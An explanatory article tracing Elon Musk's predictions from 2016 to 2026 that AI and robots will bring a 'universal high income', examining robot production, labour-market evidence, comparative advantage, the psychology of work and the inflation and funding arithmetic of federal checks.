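# Elon Musk on AI abundance and "universal high income"

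## From basic income to "universal high income", 2016–2023

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots will do nearly all work and produce so much that everyone enjoys a "universal high income" with or without a job. He adds that people may then struggle to find a purpose.

"Universal high income" is a variation on "universal basic income" (UBI), a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no means test and no duty to work. Musk forecast a basic income several times between 2016 and 2021, and first said in 2023 that the income would be high instead. How much this changed his forecast depends on the meaning of "basic", which UBI supporters dispute.

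### What "basic" means

The usual definition of basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international organization founded in 1986. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five conditions: the payment is regular, comes in cash so that recipients choose what to buy, goes to individuals rather than households, goes to everyone, and doesn't require recipients to prove poverty or look for work. The definition doesn't specify the amount or the source of the money.

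Van Parijs's *Basic Income* (2004) defines a basic income as one paid by a government of some sort, out of publicly controlled resources. The government could raise the money by taxing land, incomes or consumption. It could also own productive assets and hand out the returns, as Alaska does with a fund it built from oil royalties. Some writers have proposed creating new money to pay for a basic income.

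People disagree about how large a payment must be to count as a basic income. Some take "basic" to mean enough for basic needs, which excludes payments too small to live on. Others take it to mean a floor, of any size, under whatever else a person earns. Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, compares the needs reading to a living wage, which has to be enough to live on, and the floor reading to a minimum wage, which can be set at any level. Some national campaign groups insist on a livable amount, but BIEN and the Oxford and Cambridge dictionaries do not. A common compromise is to call a livable payment a "full" basic income and a smaller one "partial."

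Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, favor a floor. They cite proposals of about €600 a month for Belgium and €500 for France as examples of a partial basic income, which often falls short of the official poverty line. Their main concern is that people keep the payment when they earn. A conventional means-tested benefit tops up a poor household's income to a set level, so the household loses a euro of benefit for each euro it earns, and a badly paid job brings in nothing extra. A floor does not have this problem. In an example from Santens's *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?*, someone who earns $50,000 a year and receives a basic income of $15,000 has $65,000 before tax.

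Musk's universal high income is more generous than a UBI on the needs reading, but on the floor reading it is just a large UBI, as Widerquist argues in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

Santens, a basic income campaigner writing in 2024, puts US output at about $6,900 per person per month, against a poverty line of $1,255. No government could pay everyone more than $6,900, and paying that much would leave nothing for wages or profits. Santens would start at around a quarter of output, or roughly $1,725. That would end poverty as the United States officially defines it, but few Americans would call it a high income. Paying everyone an income they would call high would require a far bigger economy, which is why so much of Musk's prediction depends on growth.

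### The forecasts of 2016 to 2021

According to BIEN (2016), Musk had kept quiet about basic income until a CNBC interview on November 4, 2016. He said there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income, "or something like that, due to automation." He explained, "I'm not sure what else one would do." He was fairly cheerful about the prospect, expecting people to have more leisure and time for "more complex things, more interesting things" (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*).

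The idea was already fashionable in Silicon Valley. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, was preparing a small trial in Oakland. Swiss voters, however, had rejected a basic income by a wide margin in a referendum the same year. Not all basic income advocates welcomed the argument from automation. In a follow-up on the press coverage, BIEN called it arguably misleading to present automation as the main reason for a UBI, since many of the historically important arguments have nothing to do with it. The point about benefits that cancel out wages, for instance, would hold even in a country with no robots, whereas Musk's argument depends on them.

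Musk went further on February 13, 2017, at the World Government Summit in Dubai, in a conversation with Mohammad Al Gergawi, a minister of the United Arab Emirates. (Dubai Protocol's *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk about artificial intelligence* (2017) confirms the date.) He had earlier seen a "pretty good chance" of a basic income, but now he said, "I don't think we're going to have a choice," according to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). In the longer extract in BIEN (2017), he predicted that robots would do more and more jobs better than people, that "the output of goods and services will be extremely high," and that "almost everything will get very cheap." He stressed that he thought this would probably happen, not that he wanted it to, and said the resulting loss of meaning would be a much harder problem than the loss of income.

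In a comment added later beneath BIEN's report on the CNBC interview, the report's writer regretted its neutral tone. The writer argued that societies can decline to automate a job, and that "we are helpless to stop Elon" is no argument for a basic income. The writer was objecting to the politics of Musk's forecast more than to its accuracy, since the forecast could come true precisely because nobody tries to prevent it.

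In 2018 he repeated the prediction with a condition, writing in a social media post that a universal income would be necessary over time "if AI takes over most human jobs" (quoted in McGlauflin and Abrams, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, 2023).

On August 19, 2021, at Tesla's AI Day, Musk presented plans for the Tesla Bot, the humanoid robot now called Optimus. TechHQ's *Elon Musk says tesla robot will make physical work a choice* (2021) reported that he promised a prototype for the following year and said the robot would take over dangerous, repetitive and boring tasks. One of his examples was fetching groceries. "Essentially in the future physical work will be a choice," he said, according to the transcript in Hot Air's *Elon Musk introduces Tesla Bot* (2021). Business Insider's *Elon Musk says we need universal basic income* (2021) reported the same prediction the next day.

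Musk came closest to an economic argument at AI Day. He said that the economy is, at its foundation, labor. Inverse reported his remark that capital equipment is "just distilled labor," since people had to build the machines. By this reasoning, labor ultimately limits output, and a robot that can do general physical work, and that Tesla can build in any number, would remove the limit. It would also remove the need to hire people, who would then need an income from somewhere else. He therefore saw a need for a basic income in the long term, "but not right now because this robot doesn't work."

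The argument is coherent as far as it goes, but it leaves out resources that labor doesn't create, such as land and the ore in the ground, and more robots would not produce more of those. Musk also had a commercial interest in the argument, since he hoped to sell the robot.

### "High" replaces "basic," 2023

Musk used the phrase "universal high income" some weeks before November 2023, when it is usually said to have originated in London. Santens, who collected dated examples, reports that at an AI safety roundtable on September 18, Musk described a "very positive scenario" in which nobody would need to work. "I wouldn't even call it universal basic income," Musk said, and suggested "universal high income" instead.

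The London version reached many more people. On November 2, after the British government's AI Safety Summit, Musk spoke publicly with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, quotes him as saying, "There will come a point where no job is needed." Anyone who wanted a job for personal satisfaction could have one, he said, "but the AI will be able to do everything." In 2021 he had predicted that physical work would become optional. Two years later, a year into the boom that followed ChatGPT, he extended that prediction to all work.

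Musk then said, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." The New Statesman quotes this line along with his forecast of "an age of abundance." He uses "abundance" to mean a state in which machines supply as many goods and services as people want.

Musk predicted a high income only if AI turns out well, a condition that later retellings tend to drop. He told Sunak that AI is like a genie that grants wishes, and that stories about genies usually end badly. He thought a good outcome was likely, but said the probability of a bad one was "not 0%." In a post on December 25, he again limited the high income to "a positive AI future."

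Commentators have guessed at why Musk changed the name. McGlauflin and Abrams wondered whether he was following other technology investors who had turned against basic income. Two weeks before the London talk, Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto claiming that a UBI would turn people into "zoo animals." Santens suspects the new name was aimed at Musk's admirers, many of whom fear that a UBI would trap them on a poverty income for good.

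The verb changed too, which probably matters more than the change of adjective. In Dubai, Musk told officials that they would need a basic income and had better think about what to do, so it was a policy that somebody had to enact. In London he said that "we'll have" a high income, which sounds like something that will happen without anyone enacting it.

### Four claims in one prediction

Musk usually delivers all this in a single breath, but it contains four separate claims:

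1. Machines will be able to do nearly all work.
2. Output will grow enormously.
3. Everyone will share in it.
4. People will then lack purpose.

Musk had already made all four claims in Dubai in 2017. They need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can believe one and reject the next.

Whether machines can do a job is an engineering question, but whether output then soars depends on economics. A robot that can cook dinner may still cost more than a cook, or there may be too few robots or too little of something else that production needs. Purpose is a separate issue that becomes the main worry only for people who already have an income, since someone with neither a job nor money needs money more urgently.

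The weakest step in Musk's argument is from growth to sharing. The ordinary case for a basic income, which Morris summarized in 2016, shares his premises that automated industries need fewer workers and generate a growing surplus. But its supporters conclude that inequality will rise rapidly without redistribution, because the surplus does not reach people who have lost their wages. They want the payment for this reason, and there would be much less need for it if abundance spread by itself.

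Musk's remarks up to 2023 hint at two ways around this. One is a payment, as in the earlier forecasts, and the other is lower prices. If prices fell to a tenth of their present level, $1,500 a month would buy what $15,000 buys now, so a basic income would in effect be a high one. That could explain how he moved from one term to the other without seeming to notice a contradiction, but not where a person without wages would get the $1,500.

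Musk also told Sunak that AI would be "an equalizer" because everyone would have access to it. His example, quoted by McGlauflin and Abrams, was education, where AI would be "the best tutor." Even if he is right, free access to an excellent tutor would not give a family the income to pay its rent.

By the end of 2023, Musk had not said who would pay for a universal high income, how much it would be or how it would work. In one respect he had said less than before, because a basic income is by definition paid by a government, whereas "universal high income" had no definition. McGlauflin and Abrams noted at the time that he had not clarified how the two differ.

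### Relief before the robots

McGlauflin and Abrams's article appeared in *Fortune* on November 6, 2023, four days after the London talk. They objected mainly that workers under pressure from the cost of living want help now and have no interest in waiting for robots to take over first.

The evidence they offered is mixed. In a survey of 18,600 jobseekers, only 19% said that a universal income would ease their frustrations with work. A project in Denver gave homeless people $1,000 a month for a year. Within six months none of them were sleeping on the streets, and the share living in a home of their own rose from 8% to 34%. These results are striking, but McGlauflin and Abrams mention no comparison group, and some participants would presumably have found housing anyway. The project also chose its recipients because they were homeless, so it was not a universal income. It does suggest that,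 even with the technology of 2023, modest sums can do a lot for people in serious trouble.

Santens made the same complaint more forcefully the following year. By his estimate, paying $15,000 a year to each American adult and $5,000 to each child would virtually abolish poverty immediately, "no robots needed." He thinks the promise of a high income later serves as a reason not to tax people like Musk today. That is speculation about motive, but Musk did describe the payment as something for the future. In 2018 he tied it to AI taking most jobs, and in 2021 he said "not right now."

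Santens makes a better argument about that condition. He points out that most workers who lose a job to a machine find another, but many of the new jobs pay less. Unemployment can therefore stay low for decades while inequality grows, and a government that waits for mass joblessness before it pays anyone could wait a very long time.

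## Optional work and the question of meaning, 2024 to early 2026

Between May 2024 and January 2026, Musk repeated his London prediction in Paris, Washington and Davos and on two long podcasts. He gave a date for the end of work, added that money would disappear too, and repeatedly raised the problem of purpose. He still didn't explain how anyone would receive the income.

### A date for the end of work

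In May 2024, Musk spoke by video link to VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He described a "benign scenario" in which "probably none of us will have a job" but everyone has a universal high income, and called it "probably 80% likely" (Pringle, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'*). The figure is best read as his odds that AI turns out well. He gave no separate odds that people would share in the output, because his definition of the good outcome already included sharing.

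In Paris, Musk did not say when work would become optional. On November 19, 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, he said it would happen within 10 to 20 years and that work would be "like playing sports or a video game." He compared it to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people do because they enjoy it, although buying them is easier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*). The comparison holds only for people who can afford to buy vegetables.

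Later that month he told the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath that work would become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps only 10 or 15. He accepted that people could replay the clip in 20 years and call the prediction ridiculous (The Singju Post, 2025).

Musk stands to gain a great deal from the robots in this forecast. Less than two weeks before the Washington forum, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for him worth up to about $1 trillion in stock, and one of its targets is delivering a million robots. He also wants Optimus to account for 80% of Tesla's value, according to Rogelberg. His forecast could still be right, but the number of robots Tesla delivers is better evidence for it than his confidence.

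### A world without money

Musk told Kamath that money would eventually disappear "as a concept." He thinks of money as a "database for labor allocation," a record of who can get other people to do things, which would be unnecessary if machines did all the work. He said a trillion dollars would be worthless on a desert island because there would be nobody to hire.

But a desert island also has nothing for sale, and money rations goods as well as labor. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, asked who would get the larger home in the better location. Robots could build the home, but they couldn't create more land in that location. Musk partly conceded this when he told Kamath that energy would remain "the true currency," because no government can create it by passing a law. If people settle claims in energy, then energy is a kind of money, and some people will have less of it than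 others.

Musk's model for this future is the Culture series, by the science fiction writer Iain M. Banks. In the novels, superintelligent machines called Minds run a civilization without money or any need for jobs. No company owns the Minds, so nobody has to bargain with an owner for a share of what the machines produce. Some things are still scarce, however. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people want seats at a concert so badly that they trade favors for tickets, and a character jokes that they have reinvented money.

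### Nothing to save for

In January 2026 Musk gave a three-hour interview to *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis asked how society could reach universal high income instead of social unrest. "Why not both?" Musk replied, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He expected the amount of change to terrify people. Diamandis said he was worried about the next three to seven years rather than the long run, and Musk agreed that the transition would be "bumpy."

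Asked how a universal high income would work, Musk said, "it's not like I got this all figured out." He agreed with Diamandis that it wouldn't work by taxing and redistributing. His best guess was that prices would fall as output grew faster than the money supply, an argument he returned to in April 2026.

Diamandis then asked who would have the money to buy all these products. Musk responded with a "side recommendation" not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement," because in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter."

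This doesn't answer the question, and it is risky advice. Savings are one of the few things a person without wages can live on. Someone who follows Musk's advice and never receives the high income could be poor in old age, which is worse than having given up some spending to save money they didn't need. Many Americans already have little saved. Fortune (2026) cited a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had set aside three months' expenses, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from savings.

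Musk was no more specific at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month. He called robotics and AI "the path to abundance for all" and the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional just got more*).

### How soon could robots do the work?

After the Washington forum, *Fortune* asked several economists about Musk's prediction. Ioana Marinescu, of the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that labor is heading toward full automation but doubted that it would come so soon. AI is getting cheaper quickly, she said, while robots remain expensive and highly specialized. Because people have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, she expects "decreasing returns," with each further advance taking more effort.

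Tesla's record so far supports her. In January 2025 Musk predicted that the company would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. It missed the target, and a year later he admitted that none of the robots were doing useful work in its factories, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). In April 2026 he declined to set any target for the year, saying that the robot has about 10,000 unique parts and that production can go only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest part." In another earnings call, transcribed by AllMind, he said, "There is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks."

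By October 2026 Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus robots in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million a year. Musk expected that rate to take at least another year to reach, with the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla still needs fingers soft enough for delicate objects but durable enough for constant wear, that the custom gears may be unreliable, and that the AI needs more work. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 to practice tasks.

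易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for robots built, ordered or sold. In early December Musk predicted large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

Musk's forecast of 10 to 20 years depends much more on the number of robots than on a delay of a year or two. A million robots running around the clock could work as many hours as about four million full-time workers. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, so at a million robots a year Tesla would need about 40 years to match their hours, even if no robot ever wore out. Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas, which isn't yet producing robots, with a long-term goal of ten million a year. That rate would cut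 the time to about four years. Musk's date therefore depends on the Texas line or on other manufacturers.

### Office work

Musk told Diamandis that white-collar jobs would go first, because software can do them without moving anything physical. He claimed that AI could already do half or more of them, and that only inertia kept people in those jobs. He said competition would end that inertia, because companies run entirely by AI would beat the rest. He compared this to a laptop with a spreadsheet, which now outperforms a building full of clerks but would lose that advantage if even a few of its cells were calculated by hand.

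The Remote Labor Index offers a partial check. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. By this measure, Musk's "half" was far too high when he said it but much closer ten months later. However, a job involves more than well-defined projects, and a client whose agent fails more than half the time still needs somebody to check its work.

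Marinescu also thought companies were adopting AI more slowly than expected. Rogelberg's article on the Washington forum cites an October 2025 report from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, which found no "discernible disruption" of the US labor market since ChatGPT's release.

An overall figure can hide losses in particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In January 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley reported net job losses of 8% over a year among surveyed companies in Britain that were already using AI. Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. Amazon announced 30,000 corporate job cuts between October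 2025 and January 2026, but had said that the reductions were not about AI.

All of this evidence predates most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index. When the Yale report came out, the best agent could complete 2.5% of projects. Agents that complete 40% could affect employment very differently.

### Why a job might not pay

People could still have jobs even if machines can do everything better, because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Comparative advantage depends on what each worker or machine gives up by doing one task instead of another.

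Suppose a robot can cook 20 meals or clean ten rooms in an hour, while a person can cook one meal or clean one room. If the robot spends an hour cleaning ten rooms, it gives up 20 meals. A person needs ten hours to clean the same rooms but gives up only ten meals. Having the person clean while the robot cooks therefore produces ten extra meals, so the person's labor is still useful even though the robot is better at both tasks.

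The principle guarantees a use for human labor, but not a good wage. The person's ten hours of cleaning save one hour of robot time, so nobody will pay more for them than that hour costs. If a robot costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If it costs $1.20, the limit is 12 cents.

Much therefore depends on whether the machines stay scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that they might, because computing power is limited and its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks. Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), accepted the principle of comparative advantage but argued that machine labor could multiply much faster than the other resources it needs, driving down the value of all labor. Musk expects humanoid robots to outnumber people. If they do, Barnett's argument is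 stronger, and most people couldn't live on their wages.

The $1.20 an hour assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works for 25,000 hours, or nearly three years around the clock. It doesn't include power and repairs. If the robot does exactly the same work as a person at the same speed, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than $1.20 an hour plus the robot's running costs. A minimum wage wouldn't help, since the employer would buy the robot instead.

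These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. In October 2026 Musk said Tesla still had to make sure Optimus wouldn't wear out after a month of use. A $30,000 robot that lasted a month, or about 720 hours, would cost around $42 an hour, which is more than most American workers earn. The limit also applies only to identical work. Some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or musician, though probably too few to employ everyone.

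Low wages would matter less if prices fell as much as wages, but rents for homes in desirable locations might not fall at all. For most people, work would be optional only if they had another source of income. Samuel Solomon, a labor economist at Temple University, told *Fortune* that establishing the need for a basic income and finding the political will for it are separate problems, and asked whether everyone would benefit.

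Marinescu favors a basic income partly because unemployment insurance depends on past employment, which young people may lack if AI takes the entry-level jobs. But she fears that the winners from AI will later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" By then they might be rich enough to get their way. That is a reason to settle the rules now, when she says nobody knows exactly who will win or lose.

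### Would people miss work?

Musk has worried about how people would find purpose without work for as long as he has predicted a basic income. In Dubai in 2017, he said many people get meaning from their jobs and wondered whether they would feel useless if nobody needed their labor. Pringle reported that in Paris in 2024, Musk asked whether a person's life has meaning if machines can do everything better.

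Musk suggested that people might give AI its meaning. He said the thinking part of the human brain constantly tries to satisfy the part that produces instincts and feelings, and AI might serve people's wishes in the same way. This idea does little to help people who want to be useful themselves.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes raised this worry long before Musk. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a century, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work perhaps 15 hours a week. Their "permanent problem" would then be how to use their freedom. Keynes feared something like a general nervous breakdown, and was discouraged by how the idle rich of his day lived.

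Incomes have grown about as much as Keynes predicted. Working hours have also fallen, but they are still well above the 15 a week he expected. One possible reason, which Keynes raised in the same essay, is that people can satisfy their basic needs but perhaps never their desire to be better off than others. Kamath made a similar point when he asked Musk what people would compete for once everyone had enough, and Musk said he wasn't sure.

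Research can at least partly address whether people need work to be content. Unemployed people are markedly less satisfied with life, and lost income explains only part of the difference. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Winkelmann and Winkelmann followed the same German men over several years and found that losing a job lowered their life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. This seems to support Musk's worry.

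Retirees don't work either, but many of them are content. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used German data to study people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose markedly, even though their daily lives barely changed, since they had no job before or after. Life satisfaction changed little among people who retired from a job. The likeliest explanation is that society expects unemployed people to work but not retirees. If so, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, and might fade in a society where nobody had to work.

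Lottery winners have the money without the stigma. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their wins. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade. Related research found that Swedish winners reduced their annual earnings by only about 1% of the prize. Most of them evidently kept working, so their satisfaction is better evidence about having money than about having no job.

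None of these people lived in a society without work. The unemployed had lost their jobs while their neighbors still had theirs. Lottery winners were richer than the people around them, which can't be true of everyone at once. Retirees usually have a pension and decades of work to look back on, and they stop working at about the same age as their friends.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, raised another difficulty in comments to *Fortune*. He cited a Harvard study, begun in 1938, that links satisfaction to close relationships, and said that most such relationships now come from work. "Most" may be too strong, given families and old friends. But people who never work would have to make friends without the former colleagues that retirees can keep in touch with. A child born in 2040 might never have an occupation, and so might also lack the sense of identity that a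 retired engineer, for example, still has.

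## The April 2026 call for federal checks and the dispute over inflation

On April 17, 2026, Musk said for the first time who would pay, calling in a post on X, his social network, for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply." He pinned the post to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*.

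Musk didn't say how large the checks would be or when they would start. He presumably meant for the government to create the money, since he had agreed in January that a high income wouldn't come from taxing and redistributing. In a video clip that spread on X the same day, he said, "We're basically just issuing money to people."

Within days he offered another argument for the checks. If machines increase output, he wrote, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation," a line that Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* took from Benzinga. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* explains that disinflation normally means that prices rise more slowly, while deflation means that they fall. Musk seems to have meant deflation, which he had predicted to Kamath the previous November.

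### Money, output and prices

Musk's reasoning fits a standard equation, MV = PY:

- M is the money supply, the total of cash and easily spent deposits.
- V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar buys something newly produced.
- P is the average price level.
- Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services that the economy produces in a year.

Both sides equal total spending on output, so the equation is true by definition. Using it to predict inflation requires an assumption about velocity. For small changes, inflation is roughly money growth plus velocity growth minus output growth.

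M2, the usual US measure of money, includes cash, checking and savings deposits, and some similar assets. It stood at $23.05 trillion in May 2026, according to *M2 (M2SL)* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. M2 grew by 5.5% in the year to June. Real output grew by roughly 2.4% over about the same period, based on quarterly rates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP Price Index* (2026). If velocity were steady, these growth rates would imply inflation of about 3%.

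Musk expects output to grow faster than the money supply, which would make inflation negative. The logic is fine, but nothing stops money from growing just as fast. Musk told Kamath that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply" quickly enough, but a central bank can create money at almost no cost, however fast output grows. Fortune (2026), explaining Musk's view in June, suggested that money wouldn't grow because robots rather than people would be doing the work. But paying wages doesn't create money. Banks create it when they lend, and the Federal Reserve creates it when it buys bonds.

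A long deflation would be a policy choice, and the Federal Reserve could try to prevent one by cutting interest rates or buying bonds. Checks would be another way to put new money into circulation, and they would reach people who own no bonds. But if the checks are meant to keep prices steady, their size would depend on how much money that takes, which may have little to do with what a person without wages needs.

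There was no sign of deflation in 2026. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter, according to BEA (2026), and 2.1% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These figures don't refute Musk, because he is forecasting a much more automated economy. But a government that sent out large checks now would do so while prices were already rising.

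### Robots and the national debt

Musk also expects AI to rescue the government's finances. On February 5, 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, that without AI and robots the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt." He pointed out that interest on the $38.5 trillion national debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget.

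Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*, noted that deflation makes existing government debt harder to repay, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars and each dollar is worth more.

If output doubles while the money supply and velocity stay the same, prices halve and the economy's total income in dollars doesn't change. The debt is still about 120% of that income. The government would pay less for what it buys, but it would owe as much as before. Growth shrinks the debt as a share of income only if incomes rise in dollars, which requires more money or faster spending. Musk's follow-up post therefore supports his bankruptcy argument, but his talk of deflation undermines it.

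"Bankrupt" is too strong. As Ma notes, the United States borrows in its own currency and the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds, which makes an outright default less likely. The likelier danger is that the government creates too much money and the resulting inflation reduces what people can buy.

### A check for $60,000

If a "high income" means $60,000 a year, close to what a typical full-time American worker earns, paying that to each of about 340 million people would cost $20.4 trillion a year.

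RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, uses a round figure of $30 trillion for the US economy in 2025, and at recent growth rates it would now be around $32 trillion. The checks would equal nearly two-thirds of that and almost three times total federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion. The government already runs a deficit, which Revell (2026) reported in *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year* had reached $2 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, based on Congressional Budget Office figures.

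If the government created the whole sum, M2 would go from about $23 trillion to $43.5 trillion in the first year, an increase of 88%. If velocity stayed constant, output would also have to grow by 88% to keep prices from rising. In the second year, the same checks would increase M2 by another 47%. After five years, output would have to be more than five times its present level.

The calculation also works in reverse. Given a rate of output growth, it shows how large a check new money could pay for in the first year without raising prices:

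| Output growth in a year | New money without inflation | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (recent US rate) | $0.55 trillion | $1,600 |
| 10% | $2.3 trillion | $6,800 |
| 30% | $6.9 trillion | $20,300 |
| 88% | $20.4 trillion | $60,000 |

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that banks create no money by lending. M2 is already growing faster than output without any federal checks.

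If people left the new money in the bank, velocity would fall and prices would rise less. During the pandemic, M2 grew by about a quarter in the year to early 2021, and at first people spent little of the new money, but inflation reached 9% in mid-2022. Broken supply chains and expensive energy also contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much of the inflation came from the new money. Still, money that people save this year can push up prices when they spend it later.

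Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, replied to Musk that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it." He is essentially right about $60,000 checks at today's output, although a government that creates its own currency would suffer ruinous inflation rather than bankruptcy. But "any government" is too broad, because if output grew fivefold, the same checks would cost only about 12% of it. Creating money to fund them, as Musk proposes, would then be safe, but the government would not need to do so because ordinary taxes could cover the checks.

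Sanyal also expects AI to create new jobs in the medium term, as earlier technologies did. That would reduce the need for checks, but whether the checks would be inflationary is a separate question. The new jobs also might not pay well, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages.

### Paying with taxes

Funding the checks with taxes would move money from some people's accounts to others'. M would stay the same, so output wouldn't have to grow by 88% to hold prices steady. There could still be some inflation if the recipients spend more of each dollar than the taxpayers would have, which would raise velocity.

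But taxes couldn't fund $60,000 each either. Even a tax on all output would need a rate of about 64%, before covering other government spending such as schools and defense. At that level, the constraint is real output rather than money.

Widerquist, a philosopher, thinks a smaller payment is easily affordable. He agrees with Musk that a federal payment is the best way to make the economy work for everyone, but he calls the inflation claim "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking." He writes that it might come true, but nobody can rely on it year after year. At some point the government would probably have to restrain spending by wealthier people, and he considers well-targeted taxes the best way to do that.

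Widerquist cites a study he wrote with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar, which found that a UBI large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP. That seems very low, since sending everyone the study's payment of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child takes $4.86 trillion, or about 17% of GDP.

The difference comes from counting only the money that changes hands between people. In their calculation, a special tax takes back 50 cents of each dollar of other income until it has recovered the whole payment. A single adult with no other income keeps all $16,000. One who earns $20,000 pays back $10,000 and is $6,000 better off. At $32,000, the tax equals the payment, so the net cost is zero. Adding up the net gains of everyone below that break-even point, plus a small amount for administration, gives $783.7 billion, which is the 2.67% figure.

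This is a sensible way to measure the cost, since giving someone $16,000 and taking back $16,000 doesn't make anyone else poorer. But the calculation doesn't account for people working less in response or specify which taxes would raise the $783.7 billion. The 50% rate also comes on top of existing taxes, so people near the break-even point could keep very little of an extra dollar they earn. Widerquist and Rossbach present the scheme as a way to estimate the cost, not as a practical proposal.

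The net cost also rises much faster than the payment. Raising the payment by half, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, makes the net cost about two and a half times as large, at 6.59% of GDP. A larger payment gives more to existing net recipients and turns some net payers into recipients. At $60,000, with the same 50% rate, a single person would be a net recipient up to an income of $120,000, and far too few people would have incomes above that to fund the payments. Widerquist's figure is a good argument that the United States could end poverty now, but it doesn't show that the country could afford what Musk describes.

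### Would people stop working?

The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected to the checks themselves, however the government paid for them. Its article *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* accepts that AI will push prices down but not that it will cause mass unemployment. In its example, automation lowered the price of translation and people bought more of it. Some translators specialized in legal or medical texts, some used AI to work faster, and others left the industry.

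Displaced workers need time to find new jobs, and *Reason* warns that an unconditional income would lead many of them to stay home instead, causing the joblessness it was meant to relieve.

A large American trial of basic income offers some evidence. The nonprofit OpenResearch organized it, and OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

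Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly chose 1,000 people to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in two states and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year. The $1,000 payments equaled about 40% of average household income.

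Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in the labor market fell by 3.9 percentage points. (OpenResearch's page on an earlier version, *NBER Working Paper*, gives 2.0 points, so older accounts of the trial differ.) Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year. They used the extra time mainly for leisure.

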